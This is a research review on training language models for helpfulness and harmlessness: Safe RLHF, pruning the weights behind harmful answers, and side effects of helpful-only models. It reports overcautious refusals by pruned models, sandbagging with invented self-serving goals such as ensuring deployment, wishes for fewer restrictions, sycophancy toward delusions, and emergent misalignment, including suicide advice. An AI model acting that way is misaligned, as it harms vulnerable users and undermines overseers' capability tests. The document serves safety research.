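Constitutional AI trains its final assistant to be helpful and harmless together, in step 4 and again in step 6. The method and data sections specify that this training starts from a pretrained model, so the assistant does not inherit the helpful-only model's weights and never goes through a stage of training for helpfulness alone. Readers could easily think that the assistant is trained to be helpful first and harmless afterward, because the abstract describes tuning "the original model" on the revised responses.

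The helpful-only model supplies text, and sometimes judgements, for training its successor. This shows that such a model can be useful for making safety data, since it readily answers red-team prompts and can follow an instruction to rewrite its answers. But it provides little evidence about whether harmlessness training can reliably change a model that has already learned to comply with everything. The researchers could have tested this by tuning the helpful-only model on the same text and comparing it with the tuned pretrained model.

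A model trained on helpfulness first and one trained on helpfulness and safety together might behave much the same on ordinary tests, because a few hundred safety examples can change how a model answers plainly worded requests. A difference might appear only under jailbreaks or further tuning, if the first model's tendency to comply were still present and easy to restore. This is speculation, but the choice of starting weights could therefore matter even when both finished models refuse.

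### Putting a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence that a developer can add harmlessness to a model that is already helpful. They started from their own reproduction of Alpaca 7B, which is LLaMA 7B tuned on 52,000 ordinary instructions, and kept training the same weights. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses to test prompts, many of them about safety, to be harmful. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.45%.

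The method uses a reward model $R$ to score helpfulness and a separate cost model $C$ to score harm. Crowdworkers compare the same pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The response that explains how wins the helpfulness comparison, and the response that refuses wins the harmlessness comparison.

The workers also label every response as safe or harmful. The cost model learns from these labels as well as from the comparisons, so that harmful responses tend to score above zero and safe ones below it. An ordinary preference model has no such dividing line. The training then solves a constrained problem, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes as

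$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x, y)] \le d.$$

The language model should be as helpful as possible on average while its average cost stays at or below the limit $d$. Dai and colleagues instead require $\mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$, so raising $d$ tightens the limit in their version but loosens it here.

To enforce the limit, they use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which works like a price on harm. The language model is trained to maximise

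$$\mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x, y)] - d\big),$$

and the price changes during training. When the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. When the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k J_C,$$

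where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit and $\alpha$ sets the step size.

### A worked example of the multiplier

Suppose a model can either comply with a harmful request or refuse it, and the limit on average cost is 0. The rewards and costs in this table are invented, and the last two columns give the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.

| Response | Reward | Cost | Total at λ = 0.40 | Total at λ = 0.53 |
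|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Refuse | 0 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

If $\lambda$ starts at 0.40 and the model complies with 60% of such requests, the average cost is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 1.4$, well above the limit. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the logarithm of $\lambda$ rises by $0.5 \times 0.40 \times 1.4 = 0.28$, which takes $\lambda$ to 0.53. Refusing now has the higher total, so training pushes the model towards refusals.

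If compliance then falls to 10%, the average cost is −0.6, and the same rule lowers $\lambda$ to about 0.45. At that value, complying again has the higher total. If the process settles, it settles at $\lambda = 0.5$, where the two responses have equal totals, with the model complying 25% of the time and an average cost of 0.

So the model can meet the limit while answering a quarter of the harmful requests, because each refusal has a negative cost that offsets part of the cost of a harmful answer. Lowering the limit to −0.5 would halve the permitted share to 12.5%. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of 0 or less, but they switched to limiting the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible responses.

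Suppose the model has a third option, suggesting a safe alternative, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. This beats a flat refusal at any value of $\lambda$, and beats complying once $\lambda$ is above 0.25. Training then needs only half as much pressure to discourage harmful answers, and the user gets something useful. The 2022 red-teaming data contained few such responses.

### How well Safe RLHF worked

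Training raised the model's Elo score by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness in comparisons judged by people. These gains imply that people would prefer the trained model to the starting model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models on a fixed combination, $R - \nu C$, with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one goal at the expense of the other. The middle values, 1 and 2, did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier on both goals. Seven values cover that range only coarsely, though. If the multiplier settles at some value, a fixed weight near that value might do nearly as well, unless changing the weight during training itself matters.

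Asking crowdworkers separate questions about helpfulness and safety also seems to have helped. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. A worker who has to choose between a dangerous answer and a refusal must decide how much each goal matters, and workers will differ on this. A model trained on the single preference became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF.

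*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. Later methods summarised in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) require the model to meet the limit with high confidence, or constrain the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. None of these methods can correct a cost model that rates a harmful answer as safe. The cost models in the second and third rounds misclassified about 15% of responses.

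Safe RLHF shows that a model tuned on ordinary instructions can become much less harmful without starting again from a base model. But every round also rewarded helpfulness, so the experiment tested joint training on an already helpful model rather than helpfulness training followed by harmlessness training alone. It also did not include a version trained from LLaMA itself, which would show whether the earlier instruction tuning made harmlessness easier or harder to learn.

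### Tension inside reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness inside the models that provide the reward. They trained 54 reward models on the human comparisons that Bai and colleagues published in 2022. They used six model sizes from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, up to 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each size on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, with three random seeds for each combination of size and data.

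They conclude that mixed models often do worse than specialised ones. The next table gives each model's average accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind it was trained on. The last column is the mean accuracy of the two specialised models minus the accuracy of the mixed model.

| Model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
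| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | 5.9 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 1.0 |

In the SmolLM2 family, the gap almost disappears in the largest model, consistent with what Bai and colleagues found in 2022. The GPT-2 models don't show the same trend, but the results for GPT-2 large varied a lot between seeds. The conflict could easily be much weaker in the reward models that companies use, which are far larger.

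Tanwar and Atanasova define retention as the share of test items that the mixed model gets right, out of those that at least one of the two specialised models gets right. Average retention was 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was above 0.9 for some easy tests of ordinary helpfulness and around 0.25 for tests where a bad answer looks good.

The XSTest results show why this measure makes the mixed models look worse than they are. On XSTest, a reward model chooses between answering and refusing, so random guessing would score 50%.

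| Reward model | Requests to refuse | Harmless requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The specialised models barely distinguish between the two kinds of request. One almost always prefers an answer and the other almost always prefers a refusal, so each is right on nearly every item in one half of the test. The mixed model scores lower than the better specialist on each half, but it is the only one of the three that would be useful for training an assistant.

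The study's more original contribution is its analysis of individual neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova found the neurons with the highest average activation on each kind of data and switched them off. In the harmlessness-only models, switching off the harmlessness neurons lowered harmlessness accuracy by 12 points and slightly raised helpfulness accuracy. In the helpfulness-only models, switching off the helpfulness neurons lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7 points and raised harmlessness accuracy by about 5.

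The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. In the mixed models, switching off the shared neurons reduced accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored the result +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if the directions were opposite. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, against +0.38 for random neurons, which suggests that the two goals rely on the same neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, too close to zero to show much. The evidence for a conflict inside these models therefore comes mostly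 from how they score responses to harmful requests.

### Experiments that change the order

Several recent experiments train on the same two datasets in both orders, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a language model on comparisons without a separate preference model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

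so it makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model at the start of that stage.

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured the share of test comparisons in which training had shifted the model towards the preferred response, so the original model scores 50% by definition. Each cell gives the score after the first stage, then after the second.

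| Dataset | First goal | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0%, then 61.4% | 38.1%, then 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 41.1%, then 59.7% | 66.1%, then 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6%, then 95.9% | 51.4%, then 58.7% |

HH-RLHF is the public version of the 2022 data from Bai and colleagues. On these data, training for helpfulness pushed harmlessness below 50%, and vice versa. When the two goals were trained one after the other, the second stage undid part of the first. Starting with harmlessness gave better final results on both goals, but only by about two points.

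On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the harmlessness comparisons give a much stronger signal, the model lost none of its harmlessness during helpfulness training. Training on helpfulness alone even raised the harmlessness score to 73.5%. So the two goals don't always conflict, and the choice of dataset mattered far more here than the order. These scores come from the probabilities the model gives to fixed responses, so they don't show how often it would comply with a harmful request.

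Bhandari and colleagues also compared the directions in which the two goals changed the weights. The directions were nearly at right angles, so there was little evidence that the second goal directly reverses the changes made by the first. This is somewhat at odds with the conflicting neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova found. But those neurons were in much smaller reward models, and Bhandari and colleagues looked only at a small set of added weights.

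Two methods designed to stop the goals from interfering with each other also did slightly better on average with harmlessness first. *OrthAlign* (2025) reports an average score of 79.6% in that order and 77.3% in the other, but each goal scored higher when it was trained last. Ending with helpfulness gave 88.1% harmless responses and a 71.1% win rate for helpfulness, while ending with harmlessness gave 92.7% and 61.9%. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), the averages were 86.3% with harmlessness first and 82.1% with helpfulness first. Both methods try to protect the earlier goal, so order probably matters more in ordinary training.

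*OrthAlign* also reports that training with ordinary DPO on helpfulness alone reduced the share of harmless responses from 46.7% to 38.5%. Training on harmlessness alone raised that share to 90.4% but cut the helpfulness win rate from 50% to 35.9%.

### Sequential and joint training compared

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, compared training for safety first, for helpfulness first, and for both together. He used four instruction-tuned models that already had safety training, and tested them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate but risky, such as freeing up disk space without deleting important files. Safety here mostly means acting carefully, and refusing is often the wrong response.

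Safety and helpfulness were scored separately, each from 0 to 3. Models trained first on safety and then on helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains, measured against models trained on helpfulness alone. Plaut had expected helpfulness training to undo far more of those gains.

Joint training did not produce models that were both safer and more helpful. Across all training configurations, safer models tended to be less helpful, and a single line relating safety to helpfulness explained 77% of the variation. The jointly trained models also fell on that line. This is surprising because the joint data kept only pairs whose average scores differed by at least 2 points. On a scale from 0 to 3, a response can lead by that much only if it is better on both goals.

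This is the most direct comparison of sequential and joint training among these studies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule. Joint training had one stage and the sequential versions had two, and the joint data contained different comparisons. A fair test would train every version on the same examples for the same number of steps and vary only their order. None of the experiments described here does that for a base model. Bhandari and colleagues separate the effect of order from that of the kind of data, but their model also had safety training before the experiment, so "helpfulness first" meant adding helpfulness to a model that already refused harmful requests.

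The open recipes for Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 don't settle the question either. Both mix safety examples with ordinary requests during instruction tuning, which is a sensible default, but neither includes a version trained on the same safety examples after the ordinary requests.

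## Whether compliance can be separated from the rest of a model's character

Developers can train a model to comply with nearly every harmful request, but the training often changes other behaviour too. Some helpful-only models agree with users' delusions, say they want fewer restrictions, or disown a harmful answer as soon as the user asks about it. More careful training reduces several of these side effects, so they aren't an inevitable result of compliance. But it hasn't removed all of them, and in one case it added a new one.

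### Three meanings of separability

Helpfulness and harmlessness can be separable as data, as in the two sets of comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected in 2022.

Compliance and the rest of a model's character could also be separable as mechanisms inside the model. The weights a model needs for harmful answers would then differ from those it needs for ordinary ones, so someone could disable the harmful answers without much damage to the rest.

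Compliance is separable as behaviour if a developer can change how often a model helps with harmful requests without changing its honesty, opinions or manner towards users. Testing this requires measuring compliance and many other behaviours before and after the change.

Compliance could be separate from the rest of a model's character in the training data, in the model's mechanisms or in its behaviour, and separation in one doesn't establish separation in the others. Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on data that separated two goals, and found that the models still used many of the same neurons for both. Separate mechanisms wouldn't guarantee separate behaviour either, because ordinary training adjusts many weights at once and the loss doesn't confine the changes to the relevant ones. A developer might even separate the behaviour without separate mechanisms, by training the model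 directly on everything that should stay the same.

### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Earlier research suggests that refusal often depends on fairly simple features inside a model, though these vary between models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the weights a model needs to write the harmful answer itself, then pruned those weights by setting them to zero.

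They started with 412 harmful requests from AdvBench and a compliant answer to each. For every weight $w$, they calculated

$$I(w) = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}, \qquad L = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request}),$$

averaged over the requests. Setting $w$ to zero changes the loss $L$ by approximately $-I(w)$. If $I(w)$ is −0.02, for example, removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.02 and makes the harmful answer less likely. The most negative scores therefore mark the weights that contribute most to harmful answers.

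Many of these weights could also matter for harmless tasks, so the researchers scored every weight again on 412 ordinary Alpaca examples. This time they ignored the sign of the score, because a large influence in either direction could be worth keeping. They pruned only the weights that ranked high for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones. They tried different sizes for each group, looking for low harm scores with little loss of accuracy on trivia questions.

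The pruned weights made up between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Removing them sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

Different kinds of harm seem to share some of these weights. When the researchers chose weights using only requests for malware, pruning them also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The method did not isolate factual knowledge in the same way. Pruning the weights that mattered most for trivia answers reduced harmful answers roughly in proportion, which suggests that the method doesn't isolate every ability it is applied to.

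### Pruning before harmless tuning

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the effect persists after further training on harmless data. They tuned pruned and unpruned versions of three chat models on Dolly, then used StrongREJECT to measure harm in the models' responses to requests from HEx-PHI. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Chat model | Unpruned, then tuned | Pruned, then tuned | Reduction |
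|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

Pruning prevented most of the damage in Llama but much less in the largest Qwen model. The difference for that model is 0.071, but its pruned version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.042 across runs, so even this modest reduction is uncertain.

Tuning the pruned models on harmful examples rather than on Dolly largely restored their ability to answer harmful requests, so they must have kept much of the underlying knowledge. The recovery was incomplete, because some of the restored answers had the format of harmful instructions but no usable content.

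The method also does not reliably defend against every jailbreak. One attack fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. With 16 such exchanges, the pruned Llama scored 0.245 and the unpruned one 0.218. With 256, pruning helped, but the pruned model still scored 0.239.

### What else the pruning changed

The pruned models kept most of their general abilities, including mathematics, coding and factual recall. Their largest loss was in following instructions, partly because they became more cautious and refused too often.

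Standard benchmarks contain few questions close to the boundary between harmful and harmless, so Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about financial advice. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and the researchers suspected that pruning would affect their responses to legitimate questions on the same subject. Llama refused 2.3% of the harmless questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The two Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but they began opening many responses with an apology, which neither had done before pruning. The 14-billion-parameter version did so in 73.0% of its responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 45.9%.

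This is a serious failure to separate compliance from the rest of Llama's behaviour. Customers would notice if a model began refusing most ordinary questions about money, even if its benchmark scores still looked good.

Pruned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain the harm, although the researchers often had to supply the opening words of the explanation to get past a refusal. The sets of weights that mattered for producing, refusing, detecting and explaining harmful content hardly overlapped.

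Despite that small overlap, when the researchers altered models to stop refusing, the models also became worse at explaining why something is harmful. One version of Qwen 2.5 14B attributed the harmfulness of pirating software to the ambiguity of the word "pirate". This side effect matters more for helpful-only models than the main result does, because their developers want to remove refusals and keep everything else, and being able to remove harmful answers cleanly doesn't show that this is possible.

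### Safety training may create the separation

The separation that Orgad and colleagues found was much weaker in some base models. They compared base and chat versions under an attack that supplies the first words of a compliant answer, and let pruning lower trivia accuracy by at most five percentage points. Pruning reduced harm by 92.2% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B but by only 47.5% in its base version. It reduced harm by more than 93% in the base versions of the two Qwen models, but these already refused many harmful requests, so their pretraining data may have included something like safety training.

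The next table gives a more detailed breakdown by stage of Olmo 3 7B. It shows how much pruning reduced harm when the researchers also prevented the models from refusing and allowed a loss of up to ten points on trivia.

| Model | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 39.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B after instruction tuning | 38.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B after preference training | 94.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B after reinforcement learning | 95.6% |

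Olmo's instruction-tuning data include safety examples, yet pruning at that stage reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse more. Pruning could remove harmful answers in some other way only after preference training with DPO. The researchers suggest that safety training first teaches a model to refuse and later concentrates the weights behind harmful answers into a small group. They add that only a more controlled experiment could show whether preference training itself is the cause.

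A model instruction-tuned without safety data would probably have no such compact group of weights. The Mistral result suggests this, since Orgad and colleagues describe Mistral as instruction-tuned without explicit safety training. If they are right, safety training partly produces the separation, so a developer couldn't count on finding it in a helpful-only model, which lacks that training.

### Compliance and emergent misalignment

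Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Researchers first demonstrated it by tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. If training on insecure code can have this effect, training on compliance with harmful requests might have it too.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether harmful compliance and emergent misalignment depend on the same weights. They tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, and counted only misaligned answers outside the subject of the training data. Pruning a small set of weights before tuning reduced this emergent misalignment, although the models still learned to give the bad advice. Pruning weights chosen for one subject often also reduced the misalignment caused by tuning on another.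 Pruning the weights behind harmful answers instead did not reduce emergent misalignment.

A model's ability to help with harmful requests and its tendency to become broadly malicious seem to depend at least partly on different weights, so it may be possible to train a compliant model with an otherwise normal character. However, training on compliance could change both sets of weights, and the behaviour of existing helpful-only models suggests that it sometimes does.

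### Side effects in existing helpful-only models

The broadest study of that behaviour is *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, in which Khursheed and colleagues tested five existing models. Three were Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx 32B (a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B) and a version of Qwen 3.5 with its internals altered to suppress refusals. The table lists the main problems.

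| Problem | Helpful-only models in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Broad misalignment | Jinx, Sonnet 4, altered Qwen 3.5 |
| Leftover refusals | Sonnet 4.5, to some extent Opus 4.5 |
| Regret after complying | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Agreement with delusions | Jinx, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5, altered Qwen 3.5 |
| Compliance despite an instruction to refuse | Most of the five |

Jinx was by far the most misaligned model. Its answers to eight open-ended questions that researchers commonly use to detect emergent misalignment often recommended dangerous or criminal actions or expressed a wish for world domination. Some also included an invented system instruction to ignore human laws and values. Sonnet 4's misaligned answers were much rarer and milder, and usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Khursheed and colleagues consider this preference a natural generalisation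 from training against refusals, but potentially very dangerous in a highly capable model.

When a user asked Jinx or Sonnet 4.5 about a harmful answer it had just given, the model often disavowed the answer as inappropriate. This suggests that training had changed how the models respond to requests but not how they talk about right and wrong. In that sense, their compliance was separable from their stated values, although the result was an incoherent character that few developers would want.

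Agreement with delusions looks like the reverse problem, in which the training generalized too far. A model that has learned never to refuse harmful requests may also have learned not to challenge a user who says something absurd, since refusing and disagreeing both involve resisting the user.

Instructing a model to refuse harmful requests distinguishes two explanations for its compliance. The model might follow whatever instructions it receives, in which case it should start refusing when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's message) tells it to. Or its ability to refuse might be broken. Most of the models obeyed other system prompts but still complied with harmful requests when told not to, which favours the second explanation.

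Removing refusals can also expose bias that the refusals had hidden. Qwen models learn to refuse questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The altered Qwen 3.5 no longer refused these questions, but its answers often strongly favoured the Party and played down human rights concerns, especially in Chinese. Jinx gave similar answers and still refused some of the questions. Someone who measured only refusals in the altered Qwen 3.5 would wrongly conclude that the censorship was gone.

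Many helpful-only models were also less warm. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a break-up and then asked an unrelated question, safety-trained models nearly always expressed sympathy before answering, while many helpful-only models just answered. A system prompt that called for compassion partly restored the sympathy.

### Reproducing the problems with simple training

Most of these models' developers have not published their methods, so the tests can't show which part of training caused which problem. To investigate, Khursheed and colleagues made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used supervised tuning and then reinforcement learning on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and mixed in mathematics problems to preserve general ability.

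This simple anti-refusal training reproduced most of the problems. The models became somewhat misaligned, and generally more so as training continued. Haiku often said it wished for greater capabilities, but it only occasionally gave highly inappropriate answers to questions that didn't invite them. All the models very often expressed regret about harmful answers, and they were sycophantic and hard to steer with a system prompt. Control models trained on benign data did not become egregiously misaligned.

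Severity varied with the source of the compliance examples and was often higher when training began from a base model instead of a safety-trained one. Existing safety training may therefore give a model a stable character that limits how far the new training spreads.

Compliance generalised across languages and topics. All the harmful requests in the training data were in English, but the models also complied with most harmful requests in Chinese. The Qwen models also became less likely to refuse politically sensitive questions, although the training data had nothing to do with censorship. This tendency to generalise makes anti-refusal training efficient, but it also makes the effects hard to confine.

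### OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o

OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o had a narrower set of problems. Wang and colleagues tested it on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. The model scored 7% for misalignment, and the misaligned answers came from a few narrow areas.

In about half of those answers, a user asked an innocent question about a problem in their life, and the model recommended suicide and gave detailed instructions. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless advice about dangerous activities. Training had taught the model to answer requests for cruel insults and for help with self-harm, and Wang and colleagues think this behaviour spread to users who had made no such request. Training the model to comply therefore changed how it treated vulnerable people who wanted ordinary help, and a low average score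 can easily hide a failure this serious.

The contrast with the models that Khursheed and colleagues tested may come partly from how misalignment is defined. OpenAI's test counts malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but OpenAI deliberately excluded answers that are merely undesirable, such as a wish for more power. A model that often asked for fewer restrictions, as Sonnet 4's helpful-only version sometimes did, could therefore score close to zero.

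The researchers then tuned the helpful-only model on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples for each. It became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary GPT-4o after the same training, so safety training gave no meaningful protection against this kind of misalignment.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. If it already gives malicious answers occasionally, there are more of them to reward during training.

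The helpful-only GPT-4o was also less stable under harmless tuning. Some benign human-written datasets raised its misalignment score to up to three times its original level. Nearly all the misaligned answers were still of the same few types, so the tuning had amplified an existing fault rather than made the model generally malicious. Other datasets of correct answers left the score unchanged or lowered it. OpenAI's researchers did not find out whether this happens in other helpful-only models.

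Results for GPT-4o may not carry over to other models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the original emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it "far from universal" in 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They studied training on narrow tasks such as insecure code, rather than training to comply, but their findings are a reason to test each helpful-only model separately.

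### Training a helpful-only character

Khursheed and colleagues suspected that simple anti-refusal training goes wrong because it teaches a model to comply without giving it a character that makes sense of its compliance. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a coherent helpful-only assistant should behave, and used it in two ways.

The simpler version added conversations about the constitution to the harmful requests and mathematics problems. During reinforcement learning, a judge model rewarded answers that fitted the constitution. The more elaborate version also trained the model on synthetic documents based on the constitution, between supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, so that the model could learn the character from descriptions as well as by acting it out.

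Both versions reduced emergent misalignment and regret, while the models continued to comply with harmful requests. The models also became better at refusing when a system prompt told them to, and the Qwen models gave fewer censored or one-sided answers about China. When asked how they felt about a harmful answer, the models trained on documents very rarely expressed regret and typically replied that they had no feelings or ethical qualms about it.

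When Haiku was trained only on conversations, its reasoning often cited the constitution and included reminders that it had no reason to refuse. When Haiku was also trained on the documents, it followed the constitution but almost never mentioned it in its reasoning, which suggests that it had learned the character more fully.

The researchers also checked whether the models' activations represented other emotions when their answers were calm. They trained probes to detect representations of emotions such as guilt, desperation and calm, then compared pairs of harmless and harmful questions. For example, one question might ask which houseplants are toxic, and the other would add that the user wanted to poison a roommate. Representations of guilt were stronger when the model answered the harmful question, but still generally weaker than those of calm. The difference between harmful and harmless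 questions was about as large with the constitution as without it. The probes therefore gave little evidence that training had merely covered up a strong negative reaction, though they can't show whether a model feels anything.

Several problems remained:

- The models still often agreed with users' delusions, even though the training tried to prevent this.
- They showed more misalignment and other faults when they answered without reasoning first.
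- They sometimes described themselves as helpful, honest and harmless models.
- The models trained on synthetic documents deliberately underperformed more often.

The training may have only hidden the misalignment, so that some trigger could still bring it out. To test this, the researchers put harmful requests before questions about seeking power. The models trained on documents became slightly more misaligned after answering the harmful requests, but remained far less misaligned than other helpful-only models. The researchers also searched informally for other triggers and found none that worked consistently.

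These results show that a model can be trained to comply without the other side effects. They are weaker evidence that compliance is a separate part of the model that a developer can adjust on its own. Khursheed and colleagues had to specify behaviours such as obeying an instruction to refuse and answering politically sensitive questions fairly, because training on compliance alone did not produce them. The developer gets a well-behaved helpful-only model by training many behaviours at once, and a behaviour that nobody thought to include may still change.

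### Why developers build helpful-only models for capability tests

Developers mostly want helpful-only models for research, commonly to measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A safety-trained model may refuse the test questions, and testers can't learn from a refusal what the model could do for someone who bypassed it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run a political or social influence campaign by itself. The fully trained version refused the tasks. The helpful-only version, which Anthropic describes as having no safeguards, attempted them but remained well below the capability needed for an autonomous campaign. The refusals are evidence about the safeguards, and the helpful-only result is evidence about how dangerous the model would be if they failed. Anthropic also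 used a helpful-only version in the same kind of test for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

Such a result is reassuring only if the helpful-only model really tried. Leftover refusals, like those of Sonnet 4.5's helpful-only version, can bias a test in either direction. The next table describes a hypothetical test in which the model refuses half of the dangerous tasks, regardless of difficulty.

| Tasks | Number | Within the model's ability | Refused | Completed |
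|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Dangerous | 50 | 20 | 25 | 10 |

The model could complete 60 of the 100 tasks. Its score is 50% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures. If the evaluator leaves out the refused tasks, its score is 50 out of 75, or 67%, which is too high because the remaining tasks are easier on average. Scoring the dangerous tasks separately and leaving out refusals would give the correct 40% here, but that score would be too high if the model refused the hardest tasks most often.

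Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to correct than refusal because it looks like an ordinary mistake. Khursheed and colleagues tested for sandbagging with simple arithmetic. The model received a goal in its system prompt, then saw information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the safety-trained version. Its reasoning explicitly put the goal ahead of accuracy, whereas the safety-trained version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise.

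A developer can avoid giving a model such a goal during a capability test, so this result alone may not invalidate many tests. The models trained on synthetic documents are more worrying, because they occasionally underperformed even without being given a goal. Their reasoning included goals they had made up, such as ensuring they were deployed or preventing the removal of an ability.

Developers can look for signs of this in their test records. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of one such check. The company randomly sampled 1,000 records from dangerous-capability tests of four versions of Opus 4.6, including two partly trained versions, the final version and a helpful-only version. Another Claude model graded each record for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort, or for any sign that the tested model had considered them.

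This method works best when a model's reasoning shows what it is doing. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to underperform on purpose without ever mentioning it, though it might not mention it every time. He doubts that developers can rely on this as models improve. Comparing a model's performance on dangerous tasks and on harmless ones that need the same skills would be a useful second check, since an unexplained gap could reveal underperformance that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

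The character training that made helpful-only models more coherent could also make them less suitable for testing dangerous capabilities. On current evidence, the version trained on conversations about the constitution is probably the safer choice for these tests, because that training removed many of the same faults as training on synthetic documents, without the increase in sandbagging.
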